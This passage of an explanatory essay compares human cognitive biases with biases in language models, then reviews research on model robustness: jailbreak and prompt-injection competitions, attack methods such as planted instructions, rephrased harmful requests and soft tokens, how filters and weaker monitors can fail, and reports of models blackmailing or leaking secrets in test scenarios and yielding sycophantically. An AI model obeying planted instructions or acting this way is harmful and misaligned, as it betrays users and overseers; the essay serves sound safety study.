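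Model size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Resistance to bias generally rose with size, but the gains slowed beyond about 32 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 family is a good example because its models differ mainly in size. The table also includes QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same developer. The last column gives the share of variance in scores that size explained across all the models.

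| Bias | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion | QwQ-32B | Explained by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 20% |
| Framing | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 12% |
| Availability | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 9% |
| Anchoring | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 2% |
| Representativeness | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.59 | Under 1% |
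| Average of all eight | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.80 | |

Interpretation bias means reading a good or bad meaning into an ambiguous event, such as people laughing when someone enters a room. Availability bias means judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind.

Size may matter more than the last column suggests. The published statistics suggest that each regression used hundreds or thousands of scores, not 45, so differences between prompts add to the variance that size doesn't explain. The scoring also makes very small models look less biased than they are, because it counts irrelevant replies as unbiased. The abstract's claim that larger models can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases" is hard to interpret, because the figure matches the gap between the best and worst averages (0.822 and 0.427), and those two models differ in much more than size.

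Representativeness is the clearest case of a bias that doesn't shrink as models get larger, but it is doubtful that the supposed error is one. In one example, one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist. One wears overalls and the other wears dress trousers and a shirt. Knipper and colleagues count it as biased to pick the smartly dressed person as the therapist, because they consider both equally likely. But clothes are evidence of a person's job. Suppose 60 per cent of electricians and 5 per cent of therapists would wear overalls that day. The chance that only the electrician wears them is 0.60 × 0.95, or 0.57, while the chance that only the therapist does is 0.05 × 0.40, or 0.02. There is then about a 97 per cent chance that the smartly dressed person is the therapist. There is no reason to expect more capable models to stop giving that answer, so a flat trend here is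 poor evidence of a persistent bias.

Reasoning models did better mainly on framing, where whether a model was a reasoning model explained 21.5 per cent of the variance in scores, compared with less than 4 per cent for every other bias. In one framing problem, a patient chooses between a surgeon with an 11 per cent mortality rate and one with an 83 per cent success rate. Anyone who writes out the comparison will probably convert 11 per cent mortality to 89 per cent success and see that the first surgeon is better. Because the question gives both figures, the problem resembles the framing studies in which people see both versions, where ability sometimes makes a difference.

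More detailed prompts, including ones that asked for an objective and accurate answer, also reduced most biases. But they worsened overattribution, another name for the fundamental attribution error. Resistance to it fell from 0.67 with the plainest prompts to 0.52 with one of the more detailed kinds, perhaps because the extra detail drew attention to the person's behaviour.

### Disguised problems in 2026

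By 2026 the classic tests had become too easy to be very informative about new models. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) therefore wrote or reworded 20 probability problems with counterintuitive answers and compared them with 50 standard textbook exercises. Models from eight developers, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, attempted both sets, with and without extended reasoning.

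The average score was 0.96 on the standard exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive ones. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 0.84 on the counterintuitive set. Reasoning generally helped on the counterintuitive exercises and made little difference on the standard ones. Part of the 0.37 gap may reflect harder problems rather than bias.

A better test compares well-known paradoxes with disguised versions that have the same mathematics. The models solved nearly all of the originals, but their performance fell by more than 20 per cent on average when a new story disguised the problem. Some of the stronger models identified the original paradox anyway, so the true effect of unfamiliarity may be larger.

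One altered version of the Monty Hall problem reverses the right answer, from switching doors to staying. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors. A player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another with no car behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three. In the version by Avena and colleagues, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable "golden" sheep, which is the prize the player wants. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens a door that the player didn't choose and shows a sheep, picking at random if there are two. It is the ordinary one.

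Imagine 300 games in which the player's first door hides the car, the golden sheep and the ordinary sheep 100 times each. If it hides the golden sheep, the host always shows the ordinary one, which gives 100 games. If it hides the car, he shows the ordinary sheep half the time, which gives another 50. If it hides the ordinary sheep, he can't show it. In the 150 games where he shows the ordinary sheep, the golden sheep is therefore behind the first door 100 times, so the player should stay. Several models answered that the player should switch, which is the right answer to the original problem.

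*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found the same kind of mistake in nine models. It paired real riddles with questions that look like riddles but need only a literal answer. An invented example is "What has hands and can clap?", where the answer is a person, not a clock. The researchers tested whether a model had memorised a riddle by giving it part of the text and checking whether it could supply the rest. The better a riddle was memorised, the more often it was answered correctly, but the less often the literal question paired with it was. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the literal questions literally, whereas each of the other eight models treated them as riddles more than a third of the time.

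*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) tested seven models on tasks by Kahneman, Tversky and others. According to Avena and colleagues' summary, many of the models' mistakes came from faulty calculation or logic and were not the tempting wrong answers that people tend to give. A low score therefore needn't mean that a model is biased, so it helps to count the tempting errors separately, as Hagendorff and colleagues did.

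### The nearest equivalents of myside bias

Myside bias requires a prior opinion, and it isn't obvious that a model has one the way a voter or a smoker does. Researchers have studied model behaviours that resemble this bias. A model may stick to an answer it gave earlier in a conversation, or rate its own writing above another model's. It may also agree with whatever the user believes, which is called sycophancy.

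Sticking to an earlier answer is the closest of these to myside bias, but the model may have formed the "opinion" only a few lines earlier and may not lean that way in a new conversation. Favouring its own writing is different, because a model could prefer a familiar style without having a view on the question.

Both habits are hard to measure in more capable models because those models' own answers are more often right. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time, a rival is right 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The first model alone will be right in 0.90 × 0.40, or 36 per cent, of cases, and the rival alone in 0.10 × 0.60, or 6 per cent. When exactly one of them is right, the first model should prefer its own answer 36 times out of 42, or 86 per cent of the time. Only a preference above that rate is bias, so a model could come to prefer its own answers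 more often just because it has become more accurate. None of the benchmarks above measures this excess, so they do not show how either habit changes with capability.

Sycophancy is in one way the reverse of myside bias, because a sycophantic model gives too much weight to the user's views, while a person with myside bias gives too little weight to other people's. But the result can look the same to the user. If someone who opposes nuclear power asks a sycophantic model to assess the arguments, the assessment may share their bias.

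Avena and colleagues added a wrong opinion from the user to each counterintuitive problem. In the first version, the user gave only a wrong answer, and performance fell by 11 per cent on average. In the second, the user added a flawed argument that the researchers had written, and performance fell by 7 per cent. In the third, the argument came from a strong model that had got the problem wrong, and performance fell by 34 per cent, so a model that had scored 0.59 would drop to about 0.39.

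Every model did worse in these tests, and models that did well without the suggestion weren't much better at resisting it. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best at the original problems but did much worse when they read another model's argument. Gemini 3 Flash held up best. Extended reasoning had helped with the original problems but didn't clearly help models resist the suggestion.

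The weak link with ability needs some caution because Avena and colleagues measured how many points each model lost. A model that starts at 0.30 can't lose more than 0.30. Strong models had more points to lose, which could hide a real advantage in resisting bad suggestions.

Deference to the user also can't be the whole explanation, because the user endorsed a wrong answer in all three versions, but only the version with a plausible argument caused a large drop. The argument itself may have swayed many of the models, regardless of who offered it. A control in which the same argument came from an unnamed source, or from someone the user disagreed with, would help separate persuasion from sycophancy. Differences between models may also partly reflect how much effort each developer put into training them to be less sycophantic.

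### Does the line fall where the human theory puts it?

The table compares the evidence on people with the trend in models.

| Bias | Do abler people show less of it? | Do more capable models show less of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection errors | Yes | Yes, on familiar kinds of problem |
| Belief bias | Yes | Probably, but on few questions |
| Framing, with both versions visible | Sometimes | Yes, especially reasoning models |
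| Anchoring | Usually not | Slightly |
| Bias blind spot | No | No clear trend |
| Myside bias in people, sycophancy in models | No | Only weakly |

The order is roughly what Stanovich's theory predicts. Capability helps most where the problem makes the conflict easy to see, and least where the task involves opinion or self-assessment. However, the last two rows compare rather different things, and several entries for models rest on a single study.

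Stanovich and West found no link between ability and base-rate neglect or the conjunction effect when each person saw only one version of a problem. Yet Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4o, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V2.5 and the larger Qwen models were much less prone than people to most of the decision biases they tested, including these two. Stanovich's theory could explain this if the models were better than people at noticing that a rule of probability applies. But the models may only have recognised famous problems. A model trained on many discussions of Linda the bank teller can recognise from the wording that the obvious answer is wrong.

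Results on the disguised problems suggest that this kind of recognition accounts for much of the models' resistance to bias. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) likewise report in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* that biases developers reduce in one context often return in another. They trace the biases to human errors in the training text, to the way models process words in order, and to training on feedback from people who are themselves biased. Making a model larger doesn't directly remove any of these causes.

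Noticing seems to matter for models as well as people. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3-davinci-003 to check each question for invalid assumptions, the share it spotted rose from 18 to 54 per cent. If Stanovich's theory carries over from people, a warning like this should help more capable models more than weaker ones. Knipper and colleagues varied both the model and the instructions, so their data would allow a first test of this.

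## Capability, targeted training and resistance to attack in AI models

Robustness here means a model's ability to resist inputs that someone designed to make it misbehave. The problems in the previous section had tempting wrong answers, but most were not designed for that purpose. More capable models seem to resist deliberate attacks only slightly better than less capable ones. Training models against attacks and adding filters around them can help much more, although government testers have found a way past the safeguards of every system they have tested.

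### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and success rates

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its developer's rules, for example by helping a user make a weapon. A universal jailbreak works for many different forbidden requests. In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material the model will read for the user, such as the web page with a hidden line about forwarding emails. Injections matter most for agents, models that can act through tools such as an email account or a code editor.

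The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks

A lower attack success rate means a more robust model, but the rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition run in spring 2025 by Gray Swan AI, a security company, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Almost 2,000 people competed for prizes by trying to make 22 models, set up as agents in 44 scenarios, break their stated policies. About 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4 per cent. The organisers instead divided successes by user sessions, which gave an overall rate of 12.7 per cent. Indirect injections succeeded far more often (27.1 per cent) than direct attacks by the user (5.7 per cent).

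Attackers can also keep trying. The organisers collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. A single attack per scenario made models violate their policies in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, and ten attacks made most models do so in nearly all of them.

A model can have a low attack success rate for reasons other than robustness. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, point out that a weak agent may be unable to do what the attacker wants. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models, only 3.2 per cent of injections appeared to succeed against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a spending limit had cut its runs short. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 8.4 per cent, well below the average of 19.6, but the share of users' tasks it completed dropped from 75 to 53 per cent under attack, which would satisfy an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the work.

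### Capability and robustness across models

*HarmBench* (2024), an early large comparison, tested 18 attack methods on 33 models. Within six model families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, robustness did not correlate with size, although earlier work had suggested that larger models would be harder to break. Robustness did vary greatly between families. An attack counted as successful if the model tried to comply, even if it did so badly, so small models did not appear more robust just because they were less capable. For copyrighted text, however, an attack succeeded only if the model reproduced the text exactly. The largest models were the least robust on this test, probably because the smaller ones couldn't recite the text.

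In the 2025 competition, which tested agents, more capable models again tended to be somewhat harder to attack, but there were large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o but was not correspondingly harder to attack.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* quantifies this trend using data from the same competition. It reports an R² of 0.097 between robustness and scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a conference talk, AISI's Xander Davies (2025) gives the same figure and describes the trend as positive but not dramatic. All of these findings rest on one competition, so they don't independently confirm each other.

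*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second competition, which gives some independent evidence. In it, 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, most of them from 2025. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and did not reveal this in its final reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every attempt on a model had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about 140 tries for an even chance of breaking Claude Opus 4.5 and about eight for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would probably need more, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

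Capability, again measured by GPQA, had a correlation of −0.31 with the attack success rate, or 0.31 with robustness. With only 13 models, this result is compatible with a true correlation between capability and robustness anywhere from about −0.29 to 0.74.

Gray Swan ran this competition and wrote it up, but several developers helped design it. Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed it. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which makes favouritism unlikely.

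Wang, Han and colleagues, who have no such ties to developers, ran models released in 2024 and 2025 through several safety benchmarks for *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026). One benchmark covers prompt injection, and another, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes when a user asks for it. The last two rows of the table give rank correlations between GPQA and safety across the 18 models in their published scores.

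| Data | Type of attack | Correlation of capability with robustness |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, from the 2025 competition | Direct and indirect attacks on agents | 0.31 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Indirect prompt injection | 0.31 |
| Wang and colleagues | Indirect prompt injection | 0.29 |
| Wang and colleagues | Harmful requests from users | 0.12 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the more capable of two randomly chosen models will also be the more robust only about 60 per cent of the time. The figure for harmful requests may be lower partly because weak models can seem safe when they are simply unable to do what is asked. Llama 3.1 8B, the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, had the second-lowest GPQA score and may have been too weak to finish the tasks. Even a weak correlation may not be caused by capability, since developers that build stronger models may also spend more on defending them.

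Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more to its robustness than its capability does. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85 per cent on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more robust. Attacks succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time against Opus 4.5, 1.0 per cent against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 per cent against Haiku 4.5. Anthropic may have put more safety training into the larger models, or a more capable model may make better use of the same training, but the competition's results don't show which explanation is correct.

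### Where capability seems to help

Some studies find that bigger or better models are more robust. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 models on tasks they had to learn from examples in a prompt that an adversary had tampered with. In one series of models, the amount of tampering a model could withstand rose from 0.44 to 0.51 to 0.59 as size increased from 0.5 to 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Among models that could do the task at all, training to follow instructions made almost no difference, so size itself seems to have helped.

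This kind of robustness differs from resistance to jailbreaks. In this case the adversary is trying to get a wrong answer, so a model that is better at finding the right one has an advantage. During a jailbreak, a model may interpret the request correctly and still comply.

*LPS-Bench* (2026) is closer to real use. Models that were better at following instructions behaved more safely on long computer tasks, even when the user was trying to steer them into harm. The trend was clearest for commercial models, which probably also had the most safety training. The comparison left out runs where the agent failed to carry out the task.

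*AgentPerturb* (2026) extends the comparison to ten recent models, though it tests disruptions to an agent's work and not deliberate attacks. It measures the percentage of its normal score that each model loses, so that strong models aren't penalised for having more points to lose. A fall from 80 to 60 and a fall from 40 to 30 both count as 25 per cent. More capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was weak. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differed by one point on a general capability index, yet on one benchmark one model's loss was more than ten times the other's. The ten models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks were also almost unrelated.

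### Safety scores that measure capability

A developer can report rising safety scores without having done anything about safety if the benchmarks follow general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested which safety benchmarks do this.

They collected several dozen models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its value on that combination. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance among chat models, compared with about 40 per cent for g in people. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and correlated the two rankings. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models got safer scores.

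| Benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

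Two ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so the first three benchmarks are as closely tied to capability as ordinary capability tests are. A developer could train a larger model and advertise the resulting rise in these scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". According to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the work, around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

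ETHICS tests whether a model can tell right from wrong, while the last two benchmarks test how it tends to behave. Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the pattern, but they warn against predicting a correlation from a benchmark's description instead of measuring it. The models they tested are now old, and developers have since had time to train against sycophancy.

Wang and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and found that the result can depend on how a single benchmark is scored. In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Scores on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when both kinds of record had equal weight, but only 0.16 when just the safe records were counted. The benchmark's headline score is also flawed, because a model that answered "unsafe" every time would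 score 0.69. That is higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, although all five could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones.

More capable models tended to complete more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they were also more likely to blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding these behaviours).

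Small samples are a further problem. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two of their safety measures, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on any one comparison of ten or 13 models.

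### Extra reasoning as a defence

Reasoning models can spend more or less time working through a problem before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether more reasoning makes the company's own models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. The researchers had reason to look beyond model size, because Ren and colleagues had found that models trained with more computing power were less robust on jailbreak benchmarks.

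The clearest results came from tasks with one right answer. In some, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while an attacker who controlled part of the prompt tried to make it give a different number. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any given strength the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where the model had to answer a question from a web page containing injected instructions. OpenAI hadn't trained the models against these attacks.

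Zaremba and colleagues also asked 40 human red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, to get o1-preview to break its rules on topics such as self-harm and extremism. The model ran at five levels of reasoning, and the red-teamers didn't know which one they faced. They kept going until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels.

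| Level of reasoning | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest reasoning level roughly doubled the work an attacker had to do. The three middle levels hardly differ, however, and averages based on 20 successes are noisy. The bottom row probably overstates the benefit because of how the prompts were selected. At the lowest level, the model was tested only on prompts that had beaten it when it reasoned more, while at the highest level it was tested only on prompts that had beaten it when it reasoned less. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that beat a robust model tend to work on many models, so the test may have been harder at the lowest level.

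Extra reasoning didn't always help. When an automated attacker could freely rephrase harmful requests, it succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since a rephrased request may no longer clearly break the rules even if the answer could still help someone with bad intentions.

They list four requirements for a model to respond safely under attack: it must tell instructions apart from other text, a policy must exist on what is allowed, the model must know that policy, and it must apply the policy to the case in front of it. Their results concern only the last requirement. Extra reasoning therefore helps only if a developer has already written the policy and taught it to the model.

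Reasoning improved robustness less in the 2025 competition than in OpenAI's tests. Turning it on made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning made a negligible difference to o3-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering, was no more robust than Gemini models that don't. The competition's scenarios involved realistic company policies, which are more open to argument than arithmetic is, and this may explain part of the difference.

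In the later competition, the organisers switched reasoning off for most models. The most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, ran without reasoning, while the least robust, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran with it. These models differ in many other ways, so it is more useful to compare one model with and without reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues reran a collection of successful attacks on Kimi K2. The attacks succeeded 35 per cent of the time without reasoning and 30 per cent with it. The true benefit may be a little larger, because the collection included attacks that participants had developed against the reasoning version.

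### Training a model to resist attacks

Developers can also train resistance into a model directly. OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. The model first responds to a set of requests with the relevant rules in its prompt and reasons about how they apply. A second model, also given the rules, grades the responses. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the first model on the best responses, so it has to learn to recall the rules. In a final stage, OpenAI rewards the model for new answers that follow the policy.

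If a user asks how to pick a lock, for instance, a model trained this way might recall that its policy permits general explanations but not help with a burglary, and then look for signs of which one the user wants. It can do this without having seen the same request in training, but only if the policy covers the case.

Consistency training needs no written policy or human-written example answers. The developer records the model's answer to a prompt, adds something misleading to the prompt, such as a user's wrong opinion, and trains the model to give the same answer as before. The method can only preserve what the model already does, so if the original answer was harmful or mistaken, training will make the model repeat it more reliably.

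*RAISED* (2026) applies a similar idea to prompt injection by training a model to behave as it does in a clean context. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-27B, which was already fairly robust.

| Benchmark | Attack success before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| AgentDyn | 4.2% | 0.1% |

Robustness improved several-fold while capability stayed about the same. The model kept its general abilities and did its ordinary agent tasks about as well as before. Two other models, Gemma and Nemotron, also stayed close to their original scores on ten capability benchmarks.

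Other methods have made models more resistant but reduced their general performance. *HarmBench* includes an early example of adversarial training, in which an automated attacker keeps producing new attacks and the model learns to refuse them. The trained model had 7 billion parameters, and the type of attack used in training succeeded against it 5.9 per cent of the time. Against Meta's Llama 2 chat models, the next most robust, the rate was 30 to 32 per cent. On MT-Bench, which tests conversation and general knowledge, the trained model scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without the training. The training also helped less against attacks unlike those used in it.

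In both cases, the people who invented the defence also tested it. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted their methods easily got past defences with reported attack success rates of zero. Their own competition included SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist prompt injection. It was one of the open-weight models (which anyone can download and alter), and these were generally more vulnerable than the Claude and GPT models. Training against attacks evidently works much better for some developers than for others, and a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist people who can invent new ones.

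### Filters around the model

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it. If a jailbroken model writes instructions for a weapon and a filter deletes them, the user gets nothing, but the model has still failed. This matters because developers often report on the model and its filters together. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, vendors switched off the filters at the organisers' request, so the 17-fold difference between the best and worst models reflects the models themselves.

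AISI's best-known result on safeguards doesn't separate the effects of capability and targeted training. Its experts looked for universal jailbreaks that would get two leading systems, released six months apart, to help with biological misuse. The first system took 10 minutes to break and the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI reports that between the two releases, several companies added safety training such as deliberative alignment, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers (filters based on written rules), and quicker repair of known jailbreaks. It doesn't give separate figures for the effects of these measures.

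The comparison covers only two systems, and the starting point was low. AISI's experts broke the first system with an attack that was already public, so fixing that one weakness could account for much of the increase. They measured how long it took to get each system to comply, not whether its answers were accurate or would help a novice.

Comparing attacks on a single model is more informative about the role of capability, because the model is equally capable in each case. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. He attributes the difference to the company's investment in protecting one narrow area. AISI adds that some areas may be easier to defend because they have few legitimate uses, so a strict filter there interferes less with harmless work.

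Greater capability can even make a filter less effective. If a developer upgrades the main model but keeps a weaker one as its monitor, the main model may understand requests that the monitor doesn't. With an open-weight model, anyone can switch off the filters, and cheap further training can remove the model's tendency to refuse.

Filters can also protect agents by checking each action before the agent takes it. Zhu and Yang report that every attack they tried almost always failed against such a filter, and that the filter did not make the agent less useful. However, they designed both the filter and the strongest of the attacks. In AISI's tests, no combination of training and filters has yet stopped expert attackers, and Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve.

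## The argument from people to AI, premise by premise

More capable models resist attacks only slightly better than weaker ones. Research on human bias suggests a reason, which leads to an argument that capability alone won't make AI systems hard to mislead:

1. In people, ability does little against some biases when nothing signals the need for care.
2. The reason is that noticing the need for care depends on disposition.
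3. Capability in AI models resembles human ability in this respect.
4. Misleading a model exploits the same failure to notice.

Therefore, developers have to train models to be robust.

The first two premises are about people, so psychologists can test them. The other two apply the result to models, a step that no experiment on people can justify.

### Premise 1: ability does little without a signal

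The best evidence comes from studies of myside bias and of framing problems in which each person sees only one version. A sceptic can object that single-version studies are too noisy to reveal a link between bias and ability, and that Mandel and colleagues still found such a link on three of six tasks.

Noise is less of a problem when researchers compare groups. In the dangerous-car experiment, Stanovich and West split people at the median for intelligence and compared the gap between the two versions in each half. Individual opinions about cars largely cancel out in group averages. They make the estimate of each gap less precise, but they don't systematically shrink the difference between the gaps, so a large enough study should detect a real difference.

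The premise holds because it covers only some biases. Cognitive ability does help with belief bias and the bat-and-ball problem, so the argument works only for attacks that resemble the biases ability doesn't help with. Daniel Kahneman has observed that much of life resembles a between-subjects experiment, in which each person sees only one version of a problem. The same is true of an AI agent's work. An agent reading a web page with a planted instruction has no clean copy of the page for comparison.

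### Premise 2: noticing depends on disposition

The evidence for this premise is weaker. Actively open-minded thinking doesn't predict myside bias, though it ought to be the relevant disposition. Cognitive reflection, which once seemed to measure the habit of checking one's answers, overlaps heavily with intelligence. People may notice a trap mainly because they have met similar ones before, and more intelligent people tend to learn more from experience.

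A defender can reply that the argument requires only that noticing a problem is separate from being able to solve it, not that there is a stable trait. There is good evidence for this separation. In Meyer and colleagues' second-chance experiment, people corrected some of their errors once they knew which answers were wrong. Morewedge and colleagues' game reduced several biases and is unlikely to have raised intelligence.

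This weaker premise makes it less clear what developers should do. If noticing is a general habit, a developer could train it once and expect it to work against new attacks. If it depends on experience of similar cases, the training has to cover a huge variety of attacks, and attackers will look for the gaps. The experiments with the game can't show which is true.

### Premise 3: capability resembles ability

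The main objection is that the same training can give a model both capability and a habit of checking itself. Suppose a developer trains a model on a million mathematics problems and rewards each correct final answer. On the bat-and-ball problem, the model gets the reward if it first writes that the ball costs 10 cents, adds up the prices, gets $1.20 instead of $1.10 and corrects itself, but not if it stops at 10 cents. Training therefore strengthens the habit of checking along with the algebra, and the developer controls what the model practises more closely than any school can for a child.

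Some evidence fits this objection. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Early or smaller language models often answered "two", as many people do, although Noah built the Ark. If larger models make this mistake less often, models may have become better at noticing the error as they became more capable.

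Grzankowski and colleagues also distinguish competence, meaning what a system can represent and infer, from performance, meaning what it actually does. This resembles the distinction between ability and disposition, but a gap between competence and performance can have causes other than disposition. For example, models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry". Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit of perception, and a developer who mistook it for carelessness might train the wrong thing.

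A defender of the premise can reply that a model learns to check whatever its training rewards it for checking. Training on mathematics problems teaches it to check whether its answer is right, but doesn't obviously teach it to check who wrote an instruction before following it. A model could therefore become excellent at checking its answers with very little practice at checking the source of its instructions.

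This reply is convincing, but accepting it means giving up part of the analogy. Capability and vigilance can grow together in a model if the developer chooses the right exercises. The training that developers already do to improve capability will also improve vigilance only if it happens to include enough of those exercises.

Samuel Johnson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* that AI systems have become smarter without becoming correspondingly wiser. They describe wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis alone can't solve. Some are metacognitive, meaning they manage one's own thinking, for example by recognising the limits of one's knowledge or considering another person's perspective. Johnson and colleagues think AI systems are particularly weak at metacognition. They recommend that developers test for it and train it, which they expect to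 make models more robust.

This is close to the argument's conclusion, though Johnson and colleagues offer a proposal, not an experimental result. They also mainly discuss robustness to new environments, which needn't contain anyone trying to make the model fail.

Zaremba and colleagues make the best case for the other side. Their models often resisted attacks better when given more time to reason, and they compare a model to a judge, who applies a clear law more reliably with time to think. On this view, developers don't need to train a separate habit of suspicion, because a model that reasons well about its rules will notice when someone is trying to get around them. But developers still have to write clear rules and teach them to the model.

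### Premise 4: attacks exploit a failure to notice

A psychologist gives everyone the same problem and records how many people fail. An attacker keeps changing the problem until someone fails.

Suppose a model follows 1 in 100 planted instructions. It would look 99 per cent robust on an ordinary test. But if an attacker tries 200 different instructions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. If a more capable model follows only 1 in 1,000, the chance over 200 attempts falls to 18 per cent, but 2,000 attempts raise it to 86 per cent.

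Some attacks also have no human counterpart. Zaremba and colleagues tested "soft tokens", strings of numbers that an attacker with full access to a model feeds into it in place of words. The attacker uses calculus to adjust the numbers until the model gives the wrong answer. Without limits on the number or size of these tokens, the attack soon succeeded almost every time. This is hard to describe as a failure to notice something, because the numbers contain no message that a more careful reader would have questioned.

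In other attacks, the request may contain nothing suspicious. Zaremba and colleagues used an automated attacker to rephrase requests, and it turned one about concealing dangerous plans into a request for an educational comparison of privacy tools. A model that answers the new request may be following its rules correctly.

Still, the premise fits many practical attacks, especially instructions planted in web pages and emails. It fits even better with "Think Less", another attack that Zaremba and colleagues tried. The attacker gets the model to reason less than usual, so that it makes mistakes it would otherwise catch. The larger o1-preview resisted this much better than o1-mini, so capability may help here too.

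Because attackers can search for new attacks, a modest gain from capability is less likely to be enough. This is also a problem for training. Zaremba and colleagues compare the usual approach to "whack-a-mole", because developers train models against known attacks and attackers then find new ones. Training may therefore not be enough even if all four premises are true.

It may not always be necessary either. An email assistant that needs the user's confirmation before sending anything can't forward the inbox on its own, even if a planted instruction fools the model. The argument shows at most that capability alone won't protect a model. Developers can add protection by restricting what the model can do as well as by training it.

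### Why correlations don't settle the matter

The human correlations come from comparing different people, so they don't show what would happen if one person became more intelligent. Suppose intelligence makes people fairer to the other side of an argument, but more intelligent people also tend to know more arguments for their own side, which makes them less fair. If the two effects cancel out, the correlation between intelligence and myside bias will be zero, even though raising one person's intelligence without changing their knowledge would reduce their bias.

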